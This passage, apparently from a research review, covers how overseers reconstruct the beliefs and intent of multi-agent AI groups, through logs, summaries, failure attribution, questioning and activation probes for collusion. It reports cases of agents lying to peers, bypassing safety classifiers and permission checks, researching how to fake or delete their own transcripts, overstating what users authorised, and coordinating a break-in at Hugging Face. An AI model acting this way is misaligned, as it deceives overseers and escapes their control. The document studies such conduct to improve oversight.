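The researchers also applied the deletion test to a whole society by running a version in which agents could create artifacts but not see them. Acts that the AI Anthropologist tagged as altruistic fell to 0.31 per agent, and aggression rose to 0.12, its highest level in any version. The artifacts seem to have influenced how the agents treated one another, although each version was run only five times. The agents did not need visible artifacts to survive, since populations lasted 2,251 steps on average without them and 1,671 with them.

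### An observer that writes the history

The AI Anthropologist also writes accounts of individual agents and of communities. To describe an agent, it reads the log and tags events and patterns such as cooperation, aggression or exploration. It then checks the tags against the raw log and corrects them. Each tag has a description, a confidence score and a reference to the log, so a person can look up the evidence for any statement in the account. People need these references because the observer is a language model and can misread a log.

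Software finds communities by building a graph of the agents. Messages, meetings, parentage and exchanges of energy or artifacts strengthen the link between two agents, and theft counts as a negative link. A standard algorithm then picks out overlapping groups of closely linked agents, and the AI Anthropologist reads the combined logs of each group.

An overseer could misread such a community. The algorithm ignores the sign of each link, so two agents that keep robbing each other count as close. The graph also adds up contacts over the whole run, so a community can include agents that were never alive at the same time. A cumulative graph makes sense for studying the history of a culture, but one of the outage would put A, B and C in one community without showing what any of them believed at 14:10.

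The sequence of events can matter as much as their content. Late in one run, an artifact contained a command for all agents to report to one location, with a threat against those who refused. Several manifestos for independence followed, and then a new command with a threat to destroy unauthorised collaboration. Someone who found only the first command, or only the last manifesto, would badly misjudge what the population wanted.

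Najarro and colleagues describe this observer as embedded in the society, but it works only from the logs. The agents never see its conclusions, so they can't learn to please it. An overseer who posts a live summary where the agents can read it loses this protection, and the summary may also influence the beliefs it describes.

### How a summary loses the right answer

An overseer with thousands of messages to read might first group them by topic. Software can turn each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and put messages with similar numbers together. A language model then writes a label for each group.

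In a larger version of the outage, A has six helpers that all read the same server logs. By 14:10, the incident file contains 24 messages:

| Topic | Messages | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Load | 19 | Western servers overloaded |
| Network | 4 | Links healthy |
| Releases | 1 | A dozen releases today |

Three of the four network messages report that the links are healthy. The fourth is B's finding that the servers are sending login requests to an address where nothing answers. The group's label, "Links healthy", fits its typical message, so nobody will look there for B's finding. The overseer approves more servers in the western region, but they copy the region's faulty address table, and logins keep failing.

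Each label in the table fairly describes most of the messages under it. But the summary treats frequency as importance, and the one message that could have prevented the mistake was rare. The 19 messages about load also look like strong support, although they all come from one set of logs.

A more useful summary would count sources instead of messages and keep any finding the leading view can't explain. In this case, it might read: "Leading view: overload (seven agents, one set of logs). Unexplained: login requests go to a dead address (B, network data)." This is about twice as long as the three labels together but still takes only a few seconds to read, and it gives the overseer a reason to wait.

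### Summaries in layers

Even a good summary leaves things out, so readers need a way back to the original messages. In *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a tool that presents a group's work in three layers. They first interviewed eight developers of multi-agent systems. All eight found it mentally demanding to work out from the logs what their agents had done, and some took notes to reconstruct the plan.

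The top layer of DiLLS shows the group's successive plans, why each one failed, and whether each action in a plan finished, failed or never started. Clicking on an action lists the operations behind it, with a short summary of each result. Clicking on an operation opens the raw log. In the outage, an overseer could go from the failed action "add servers" to the three attempts to start a server, and then to the error message.

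DiLLS works with groups that have an orchestrator, an agent that plans the work and assigns it to the others. Some of what its top layer shows isn't in an ordinary log, so the tool uses structured prompts to get the agents to evaluate their progress and explain changes of plan.

Twelve developers tested DiLLS on failed runs of Magentic-One, a five-agent system from Microsoft. Each had 20 minutes to diagnose one run with DiLLS and another 20 to diagnose a different run with a plain chronological log. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log. They were also more confident with DiLLS, at 4.50 on a five-point scale compared with 3.42. Three developers examined each run with each tool. All three reported the same failure in 58 percent of cases with DiLLS and 20 percent with the log.

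Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no answer key, so these figures count all the failures people reported, whether or not they were right. The developers had to support their findings with evidence, which should have excluded wild guesses. But people who read the same summary may agree because it draws their attention to the same places, and a misleading summary could also make them more confident. The participants also knew that every run had failed, while an overseer watching a live group would first have to notice the failure.

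One participant's experience shows why the bottom layer matters. The agents had been looking for a table in a research article. After a change of plan, they found the article's web address a second time, still failed to get the information, and recorded this as progress. Puzzled, the participant opened the details and saw that the agents did not seem to have considered everything the earlier plan had found. The progress marks were the agents' own opinion of their work, and she could correct it only because she could open the log with one click.

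### Finding the step that went wrong

*Failure attribution* means finding which agent and which step caused a failure. Another language model, called the judge, usually does this. According to *BLADE* (2026), the basic methods are to give the judge the whole log at once, show it one step at a time, or have it repeatedly choose which half of the remaining log contains the error.

Judges are scored on step accuracy, which is how often they pick the right step, and agent accuracy, which is how often they pick the right agent. Agent accuracy is the easier test, because a judge that picks the wrong message from the right agent still gets credit. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that step accuracy is markedly lower than agent accuracy for every method tested on Who&When, the benchmark that most of this research builds on. Agent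 accuracy can also overstate a judge's skill, because guessing often succeeds when groups are small. Of the 121 failed Who&When runs used in *POIROT* (2026), 23 have two agents, 89 have three and 9 have four, so a judge that guessed at random would name the right agent about 36 percent of the time.

The largest recent benchmark, Who&When Pro, contains 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators made each one by introducing an error at one step of a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. They therefore know for certain which step caused the failure, which is hard to establish for natural failures.

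However, the wording of a step can reveal that an error was inserted there. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) trained a simple classifier that saw the reasoning from only one step at a time. In the two agent systems that record reasoning, it picked the faulty step in 95 to 100 percent of runs. GPT-4.1, judging the logs of one of these systems, picked it in 58.8 percent. The classifier never saw how one step led to the next, so it must have recognised the wording of the inserted step rather than traced the cause of the failure. A judge trained on this benchmark might learn to do the same, which would be useless in a real outage.

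Groups are also harder to diagnose than single agents. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes the single-agent runs in Who&When Pro from its tests because judges already diagnose nearly all of them correctly, and uses 1,750 group runs instead.

It isn't always clear which step should count as the cause of a failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) looks for the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure, while *CoEvo-RSI* looks for the step at which the failure becomes unrecoverable, and these can be different steps. For example, suppose A falsely writes in the incident file at 14:10 that B has ruled out a network cause. B closes its task at 14:18 without rereading the file, and C restarts a healthy database at 14:20. The earliest error is A's, but B could have corrected it until 14:18, so the failure arguably became unrecoverable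 then. Someone else might blame C for restarting the database without testing it.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for several defensible answers about what caused a failure. It found that language models do well if they answer many times, with settings that make their answers vary, and the benchmark scores them against a range of human views. A list of three places where someone could have stopped a failure is more useful than one culprit to an overseer who wants to prevent the next one.

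All of this work starts after something has gone wrong. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that Who&When Pro begins with runs known to have failed and does not test whether a judge could give a warning during a run without too many false alarms.

### Asking every member the same question

An overseer can ask the agents questions instead of reading what they happened to write. The answers are easiest to interpret if every agent gets an identically worded question before it sees anyone else's answer. It is best to question copies of the agents, because the question might change what the group does next.

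At 14:10, the overseer might ask: "What is causing the failed logins, what is your evidence, and what would change your mind?"

| Agent | Cause | Evidence | Would change its mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Overload | Timeouts since 14:05 | New servers fail too |
| B | Wrong address | Requests get no reply | The address answers |
| C | Unknown | A dozen releases, none checked | Any link to a release |

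A majority vote would be useless here because each agent gives a different answer. But the disagreement between A and B can be tested quickly by sending a request to the address and seeing whether anything replies. A's last answer also shows that A would notice its mistake only after the group had spent time and money on new servers.

When two agents, A and B, disagree, the overseer needs to know why. They may have different evidence, they may interpret the same evidence differently, or one of them may be out of date. The difference may also be chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Asking each agent several times shows how much its answers vary. If the answers are stable, the overseer can give a copy of A the evidence B has and see whether it changes its answer. If it does, the group has a communication problem that passing on a message can fix.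 If it doesn't, the two agents are reasoning differently, and the overseer will have to examine the evidence personally.

Agreement among agents also needs checking, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. A model inclined to sycophancy, or telling people what they seem to want to hear, may also say yes to a leading question such as "Did the release cause this?"

Najarro and colleagues reviewed the evidence and concluded that a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions about its own states are both unreliable on their own, even after training meant to make them faithful. Models can reason in ways that do not appear in their text, and they can pretend to share the aims of their training. More recent studies find that models have a real but limited ability to report on their internal states, and that it depends on the context. Najarro and colleagues therefore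 recommend comparing several channels and treating self-reports as only one piece of evidence.

Some of an agent's answers are much easier to check than others. An overseer can check the answer to "Which files have you read?" against the log. The answer to "What will you do if the database replies?" is a prediction, which the overseer can test by giving a copy of the agent a reply from the database. The overseer has no such check for the answer to "Why did you suspect the servers?", and the agent may give a plausible reason that played no part in its decision. If an overseer asks 50 questions about what the agents will do and 45 of the predictions come true, the overseer has some measured evidence for believing these agents about their plans, but that doesn't show that their explanations are right.

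### How laboratories watch their teams

The companies that run the largest groups mostly rely on automatic checks of individual actions, combined with limits on what agents can reach. In the Fermat project, Martin and colleagues put each of the 1,000 agents in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment with no internet access. The only way out was a gateway, which passed requests to the language model, the shared database and the store of code. Everything the agents exchanged therefore went through the gateway, which they did not control and where an overseer could keep a complete copy. Anthropic holds that no single layer of defence is enough to contain a team of agents, so the sandboxes were used alongside the classifier and the offline monitor.

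The team's record of progress was also unusually trustworthy because, unlike an incident file, it had a grader. The grader checked each proof an agent submitted, so nobody had to rely on the agent's own claim that it had finished.

Monitoring agents' everyday work can reveal when they bypass safeguards. Anthropic reports that monitoring of its staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1 found rare cases in which the model got around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks. In very rare cases, it started other agents with the permission checks turned off. These events made up less than 0.01 percent of the monitored outputs, and the model was trying to complete the user's task, with no sign of a goal of its own. A rate of 0.01 percent would still mean 100 events per million outputs, and the figure includes only events that the monitoring detected.

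After three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced better containment and monitoring. It names motivated reasoning as one cause of the incidents. Reading agents' reasoning can therefore give false reassurance, because a model can write a careful argument for something it was already set on doing.

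A more basic weakness of checking actions one by one is that it can miss harmful work divided among several agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that many monitoring techniques will not simply extend to groups. It cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which the attackers divided harmful tasks among several agents and Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch them. A monitor that reads one agent at a time may see only ordinary requests. To detect the campaign, it would have to connect requests from different agents that serve the same end. This is the same work as rebuilding who influenced whom, but done while the group is still running.

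### When agents write for an audience

Agents sometimes write to influence their readers. In TerraLingua, one agent claimed in an artifact called FoodWarning1 that food was scarce in the south. In its private reasoning, the agent said the purpose was "to mislead others into thinking the south is sparse". An observer who read only the shared artifacts would have concluded that the group believed food was scarce there, when at least one member knew the warning was a trick.

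A record can also mislead without containing anything false. Another agent announced that it was taking more energy from a neighbour, and the neighbour took some back in what it called self-defence. Two steps later, the first agent said it was creating a log "to document mutual energy theft". The theft was mutual by then, but someone who read only that description would not learn who had provoked whom.

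Agents may also target the overseer's records. METR found that agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, because they wrongly believed that the software scoring them would check how they had obtained their results. They got as far as building working prototypes for faking tool calls. In the cases that Anthropic's monitoring caught, Mythos 5.1 sometimes overstated what the user had authorised, so an overseer who searched those logs for evidence of permission would have found claims of permission that the user never gave.

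These examples show that what agents write is weaker evidence of what the group believes and intends, but it is still useful. Agents that coordinate through text have to tell one another what to do, and a message that would mislead an overseer may also mislead the agents it is meant to instruct. The agent that wrote FoodWarning1 could deceive the others alone, but if it had wanted three partners to help keep everyone out of the south, it would have had to explain the plan to them, and the logs would have recorded the explanation. Overseers lose this advantage if agents develop a private code, or if they coordinate without messages, as the sellers in Anthropic's pricing game did.

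So it makes sense to trust a record less if an agent could easily have falsified it or had a reason to. A log kept by a gateway outside the sandboxes is good evidence of what the agents sent and received. Messages that other agents relied on are the next most reliable, since a false one would often have caused visible trouble. Explanations written for the overseer deserve the most caution, especially if the agent expects them to affect its score or permissions. If B tells the overseer that it has tested the address, the overseer should look for the request in the gateway's log.

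## What did investigators learn when they reconstructed the beliefs of 1,200 agents?

In August 2026, three investigators published a reconstruction of what about 1,200 agents had believed and wanted during a break-in the month before. Two of the investigators worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They had nearly all the messages the agents exchanged and most of the agents' private written reasoning, so their report gives an idea of how well people can read a large group of agents when they have good access.

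### The incident

From 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit a given weakness in a piece of software. To pass, an agent had to use that particular weakness to retrieve a piece of data called the flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that this can't be done for 30 to 40 percent of the programs, so many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found one another on an improvised message board and began to look for ways to cheat. About 700 later took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which compromised parts of the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed the incident two days later. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest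 ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had a copy of the message board, which had 1.2 million entries. These were mostly fragments of files, and together made up more than 70,000 messages and files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens.

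Nobody could read all of this in six days, so the investigators had other agents, running GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the reading. These analyst agents searched the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as helping other agents or deceiving humans, and rated the examples they found. They also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. METR estimates that the model use cost about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI covered this with free credits.

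### How complete was the record?

By the second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much of the group's activity these covered, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages were about Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages on the same subject and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity.

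For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time a simple search had picked out every agent that appeared to have used the main board. The investigators drew another 100 messages, and an analyst traced 93 of them to the exact action that produced them. For six more, the analyst probably identified the agent but not the action. If the sample was random, the result is compatible with a true share of messages traceable to an exact action of about 86 to 97 percent.

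METR concludes that the agents in its collection produced well over 95 percent of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a little over 90 percent of it. The rest is missing mainly because some transcripts end early and others lost a section when the agent's computer restarted.

The first collection would have been a poor basis for describing the group, because most of the activity was missing and OpenAI had chosen what was included. Without the random sample, the investigators might not have known how much was missing. However, the test starts from messages on the main board, so it can't detect communication elsewhere. Agents did use other channels, but METR's searches suggest that these carried a small minority of the relevant messages.

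### Sorting and dating the messages

Simple text patterns sorted about 93 percent of the board's entries by type. That figure overstates how well the patterns worked, because most entries were file fragments and many of those were easy to recognise. More than half of the roughly 152,000 entries not identified as fragments remained unsorted, though METR suspects that most of these were fragments too. Of the messages that the patterns could sort, just over half shared information or ideas, and a little over a quarter were questions or requests.

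The investigators needed the transcripts to understand the messages, because a typical message was a string of abbreviations that meant little to anyone who didn't know what its writer and readers were doing. An analyst went through each transcript, picked out the most important messages the agent had written or read, and summarised them in context. Another model then sorted the messages by project. It could not reliably tell two of the main projects apart, so the investigators merged them.

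The analyst also rated, from 1 to 5, how much each message had changed what its reader did. For some charts, the investigators squared these ratings so that influential messages counted for much more. On the afternoon of 11 July, more than half of all messages concerned Hugging Face, but around 90 percent of those rated highly important did. Counting messages alone would have underestimated how far the break-in had taken over the group's work. The ratings are an AI's judgement, and METR reports no test of their accuracy.

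The investigators also had to put events in order, because a message could only have influenced an agent's action if the agent read it first. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run. They therefore used moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and filled in the gaps by assuming that every step took equally long.

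To test the method, the investigators hid known times and estimated them from the times on either side. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. But known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches that were easy to date. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates for those were within a few minutes.

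The investigators could distinguish copying from coincidence by looking at both the timing of agents' actions and their private reasoning. For example, two agents introduced the same convention for organising replies about five hours apart. In its reasoning, the second agent presented the convention as its own idea, and METR believes it was. Later, a third agent looked at a seven-minute-old example and explicitly decided to copy it.

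The agents could be wrong about their own history. Messages from the agent that founded the board had inspired many others to start messaging, but the founder thought they had discovered messaging on their own at the same time. Anyone who relied on the founder's reasoning to learn the group's history would have repeated its mistake.

### A false belief that organised the work

Within about four hours, agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any ExploitGym task, according to METR. As far as the investigators know, an agent could have submitted this flag and received a perfect score. But the agents had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in an unintended way. OpenAI did not use such a scorer, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past one.

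The messages alone would have revealed this belief, because agents stated it when they briefed one another. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag by the wrong route, and they sometimes warned newcomers not to look. The private reasoning shows that the belief also guided decisions. One agent dropped a planned experiment partly because it expected a strict judge to reject the result. Neither the messages nor the reasoning could show that the belief was false, so the investigators also needed to know how OpenAI had set up the test.

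The group did correct some of its other mistakes. When the agents' computers began to restart without warning, some agents blamed a shortage of memory. That theory lost support after others reported restarts without a shortage. The belief about the scorer may have lasted because agents could rarely report back on it. An agent could observe a restart and post about it on the board afterwards, but the scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its work and stopped, so agents rarely had a chance to report how it had scored them.

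### Why they attacked Hugging Face

When the incident became public in July, The Decoder summarised OpenAI's account as agents breaking into Hugging Face to steal solutions for a benchmark. METR came to a different view. An analyst read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals, and tagged every reason it found:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
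|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Gain access to shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| See what might turn up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| Reset the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

When the analyst had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose learning about the scorer for about 60 percent of agents and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30 percent. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. An agent might want another agent's transcript because it contained a solution or might reveal how the scorer had treated that solution.

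A simpler argument supports METR's view without relying on the labels. The agents could already produce the flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. A stolen flag would have given them nothing new, while information about the scorer might have helped them get a flag accepted.

OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day as METR's, describes the agents' goal as solving the evaluation tasks. The two accounts are compatible if the agents wanted to pass the test and tried to understand the scorer as a step towards that. But an overseer would expect different measures to prevent the attack depending on which account they relied on. Locking away the answers should have removed the agents' reason to attack if they wanted answers, but clearly explaining how scoring worked might have done more if they wanted to understand the scorer.

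### How far one coordinator reached

About ten hours after the board began, its founder passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. This successor became a leading coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. METR estimates that it issued around 10 percent of all assignments while it was active, with its share falling from about 20 percent at the start to about 5 percent by 11 July as other coordinators took over.

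Its influence went further than its own messages, because agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to it. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 50 percent.

The coordinator would still have been a poor guide to the group's intent. It was not one of the main organisers of the break-in, and only a quarter of the agents in the table above cited an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining. The coordinator also had its own hope that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs the agents had to exploit. When the agents it sent to look found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, as we would expect if the connection was what it wanted. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may just have run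 out of budget.

Some agents put their own scores at risk by agreeing to experiments that would probably make them fail, because the results might help others. Other agents pressured them, sometimes by arguing that a poisoned agent had nothing to lose. An overseer who read only the requests would not have known whether the volunteers were persuaded. In their reasoning, some volunteers weighed their remaining budget against the benefit to the others and decided that the sacrifice was worthwhile.

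The findings therefore depended on different kinds of evidence:

| Finding | Evidence needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More messages shared information than asked for it | Messages | The wording usually shows the type |
| Agents knew the break-in was outside their task | Private reasoning | They often acknowledged this in their reasoning |
| Learning about the scorer was the main motive | Mostly private reasoning | Agents that did the same work had different reasons |
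| A false belief about the scorer shaped the work | Both, plus OpenAI's account | Messages show it spreading, reasoning shows its effect, and the account shows it was false |
| One coordinator's work reached many agents | Both | Messages contain the assignments, and transcripts show who took them up |
| Agents accepted risks for one another | Both | Messages show the request, and reasoning shows why they agreed |

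Agents signed their messages with names they had chosen, and METR did not know at first whether each name belonged to one agent, so the number of agents was uncertain. By comparing messages with transcripts, investigators could later trace almost any message to its writer. They found that the names were usually reliable, although some agents had been mistaken for others.

The agents' private reasoning also included doubts that they did not act on. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did. In one case, an agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent refused on ethical grounds, and the first accepted this. Both treated the board as an authority, although it had no right to approve anything.

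### When the analyst takes the agent's side

Most of these findings passed through GPT-5.6 Sol analysts before a person saw them. METR found these analysts often unreliable and less sensible than human researchers. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, which an early search for deception missed. As far as METR could tell, all of the falsification occurred in small tests.

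The analysts also tended to see events as the agents in the transcripts saw them. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as harmless. The analyst that wrote up the case did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, and it said the first analyst might have made the behaviour sound too serious. One of its reasons was that the other agents on the board had approved the change.

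This is a particular problem for anyone trying to recover a group's beliefs. To explain why the agents acted as they did, an analyst has to understand how the situation looked to them, but it also has to keep that view separate from its own. If it doesn't, it may still report accurately what the agents believed, but it will repeat their excuses when an overseer asks what they did. METR warns that its report may therefore be too charitable about the agents' reasoning and may make their coordination look more impressive than it was.

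The AI analysts may even have misled the investigators on purpose. They ran on one of the two models involved in the incident, and that model had cooperated with other agents in work it knew to be unwanted. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but is not confident that it would have caught them. It defends using AI analysts on the grounds that three people could not otherwise have examined so much material in the time they had. Better prompts helped somewhat, and the investigators read many messages and selected passages themselves.

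The evidence is strongest where the investigators measured their own errors, as they did for the coverage of the transcripts and the timing of actions. They published no comparable error rates for the searches for motives, deception or attempts to alert humans. The missing error rates matter most when a search finds little. The analyst found three to six agents that considered alerting someone, which could mean that few did or that the analyst missed most of them. Investigators could test this by planting known examples in copies of the transcripts and counting how many the analyst finds. A model from another company could also repeat part of the work, although it might make similar mistakes.

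The investigators could not test their explanations on the agents either. OpenAI had restricted access to the research model that ran most of them, and said that its own researchers could not use it. So nobody could rerun an agent without the false belief about the scorer and see whether it still attacked Hugging Face. METR's account of the motives rests on what the agents wrote and did during a single series of events.

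### What OpenAI put out of bounds

OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. These covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the role of the benchmark. It was out of scope for the investigators to examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, or how effective OpenAI's safeguards were.

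OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so readers must rely on paraphrase for much of the evidence. One could object that an investigation on these terms is not fully independent, especially when the investigators may want to be invited back.

METR replies that it took no payment and that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. It credits OpenAI with sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice inviting the investigators back to fill gaps they had pointed out. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from allowing such investigations influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. Readers can reasonably trust the report's findings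 within its scope without treating them as a verdict on OpenAI.

Many of the redactions protected OpenAI's intellectual property. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, doubts that this justifies limiting access. She points out that outsiders can examine nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect.

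Khlaaf has a more basic objection, which is to crediting the models with autonomy or intent. In an interview presented by the AI Now Institute, she calls this a "convenient framing" because it lets OpenAI avoid responsibility for neglecting basic engineering. OpenAI's report gives her argument some support. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert and linked it to ExploitGym agents that were using an improvised message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand how significant the agents' communication was.

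But identifying what the agents were trying to achieve does not excuse the failures of OpenAI, which ran them. The June alert also shows that finding a group's messages is of little use unless someone with the power to stop the group understands them.

The limit on dates also matters, because the agents had used message boards before. According to OpenAI, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in May. In September, Fortune (2026) reported on another message board attributed to OpenAI agents, this one on a German wiki. After the Hugging Face incident, two members of the US Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said the company had refused to answer.

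The earlier boards could help explain why agents often seemed to understand messages that looked far too short to make sense on their own, which had puzzled the investigators. METR suggests that the agents shared a background because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. OpenAI's report adds that the research model was trained while agents were already using such a board. The model may have learned there how to find and work with other agents, but the investigation did not cover how training had shaped this behaviour. If the model did learn this way, some of the group's shared assumptions were already in it before the first message of July, and that month's messages and transcripts would not show where those assumptions came from.

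## Can a group's intent be read from its members' internal activations?

METR's investigators learned why agents attacked Hugging Face mainly from the agents' private written reasoning. This evidence may be getting weaker. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, has moved towards nearer-term safety work partly because models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Even when an agent writes nothing useful, anyone who runs the model can still record its activations.

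### Scoring one agent

In Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, the activation at each layer and token is a list of 5,120 numbers. A linear probe reduces that list to a single score. To train one, researchers collect activations from agents whose behaviour they already know, such as colluders and honest agents. They rescale each number so that it has a mean of zero and a variance of one. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then finds a weight for each number so that the weighted sum separates the two sets as well as possible. The weights, scaled to length one, form a direction d, and the score of a new agent with activation z is

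s = z · d = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

If activations had only two numbers and the weights were 0.8 and 0.6, an agent with the activation (1.5, 0.5) would score 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5, and an agent with (−0.5, 0.5) would score −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1. The first agent's activation looks more like those of the colluders in the training data.

Researchers often summarise a probe's accuracy with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, here a colluder or a colluding group, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring would give 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

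An overseer also needs to know how the probe performs when false alarms must be rare. To measure recall at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, researchers set the threshold so that at most 1 percent of negative cases exceed it, then count the share of positive cases that do. This recall can be low even when the AUROC is high. Suppose 20 of 1,000 honest groups score higher than every colluding group, and the other 980 score lower than all of them. The AUROC is 0.98, but a threshold that flags at most ten honest groups is too high to flag any colluding groups.

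### Which agents are in it together?

Suppose the outage team has a fourth agent, D, and some of the four may have secretly agreed to hide the faulty release. The overseer has a score for each agent but doesn't know which agents, if any, are involved. Four agents can form 11 groups of two or more, and 20 agents can form more than a million.

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) treat this as a hypothesis-testing problem. They count a group as colluding if its members have communicated, directly or indirectly, and all take an action that harms others. Their definition deliberately leaves out what the agents want.

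For each possible group G, the likelihood ratio compares two explanations of the scores:

Λ(G) = probability of the scores if G colludes / probability of the scores if nobody does

Since the overseer doesn't know G, there are two natural ways to combine the ratios. One takes the largest:

Λ_max = max Λ(G)

The other takes a weighted average, with weights π(G) that add up to one:

Λ_avg = Σ π(G) Λ(G)

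Suppose honest agents' scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and colluders' scores follow one with a mean of 2 and the same standard deviation. A member with score s then has a likelihood ratio of e^(2s − 2) for collusion over honesty. If the scores are independent, the group's ratio is the product of its members' ratios.

| Agent | Score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
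| A | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| B | 1.9 | 6.05 |
| C | 1.4 | 2.23 |
| D | −0.5 | 0.05 |

The maximised ratio is 6.05 × 2.23 = 13.5, for the group of B and C. Adding A would reduce the ratio to 2.7. The equally weighted average over all 11 groups is only 1.7, because the other ten all include A or D.

The ratio of 13.5 is weaker evidence than it looks because it belongs to the most suspicious of 11 groups, chosen after the groups were scored. About one honest team in twenty would produce a maximum that high, so an alarm with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would not go off. The averaged ratio is easier to interpret because its mean across honest teams is exactly one, but it doesn't identify particular agents.

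Rose and colleagues define the averaged ratio without testing it. From the maximised ratio they derive two simpler tests. Peak Suspicion uses only the highest score, which is the right choice if collusion raises the score of just one member. Deception Split subtracts the mean of the two lowest scores from the mean of the two highest, which is right if exactly two of the four collude and both scores rise by the same unknown amount. Here are the results for the team above and for a second team:

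| Test | Scores 1.9, 1.4, 0.2, −0.5 | Scores 2.6, 0.4, 0.3, −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Deception Split | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Maximised ratio | 13.5 | 7.4 |
| Averaged ratio | 1.74 | 1.67 |

Peak Suspicion ranks the second team as more suspicious, while the other three tests rank the first team higher. A test is uniformly most powerful if no other test with the same false-alarm rate catches more cases, whatever the colluders are like. Rose and colleagues know of no such test for an unknown subgroup of colluders and doubt that one exists. The best test depends on how many agents collude and how strongly colluding affects their activations, and the overseer knows neither in advance.

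The overseer could also gather evidence over several rounds by multiplying the averaged ratios. If the alarm sounds only when the product reaches 100, and the model of honest agents is right, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long the monitoring lasts. At 1.74 per round, the alarm would sound in the ninth round. But each round has to supply new evidence. If B scores high every time for the same harmless reason, such as an unusual prompt, multiplying the ratios counts that reason nine times. Rose and colleagues describe this kind of test but leave trying it to future work. They also acknowledge that the scores of different agents are generally not independent, although they assume independence in their formulas.

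### Near-perfect results

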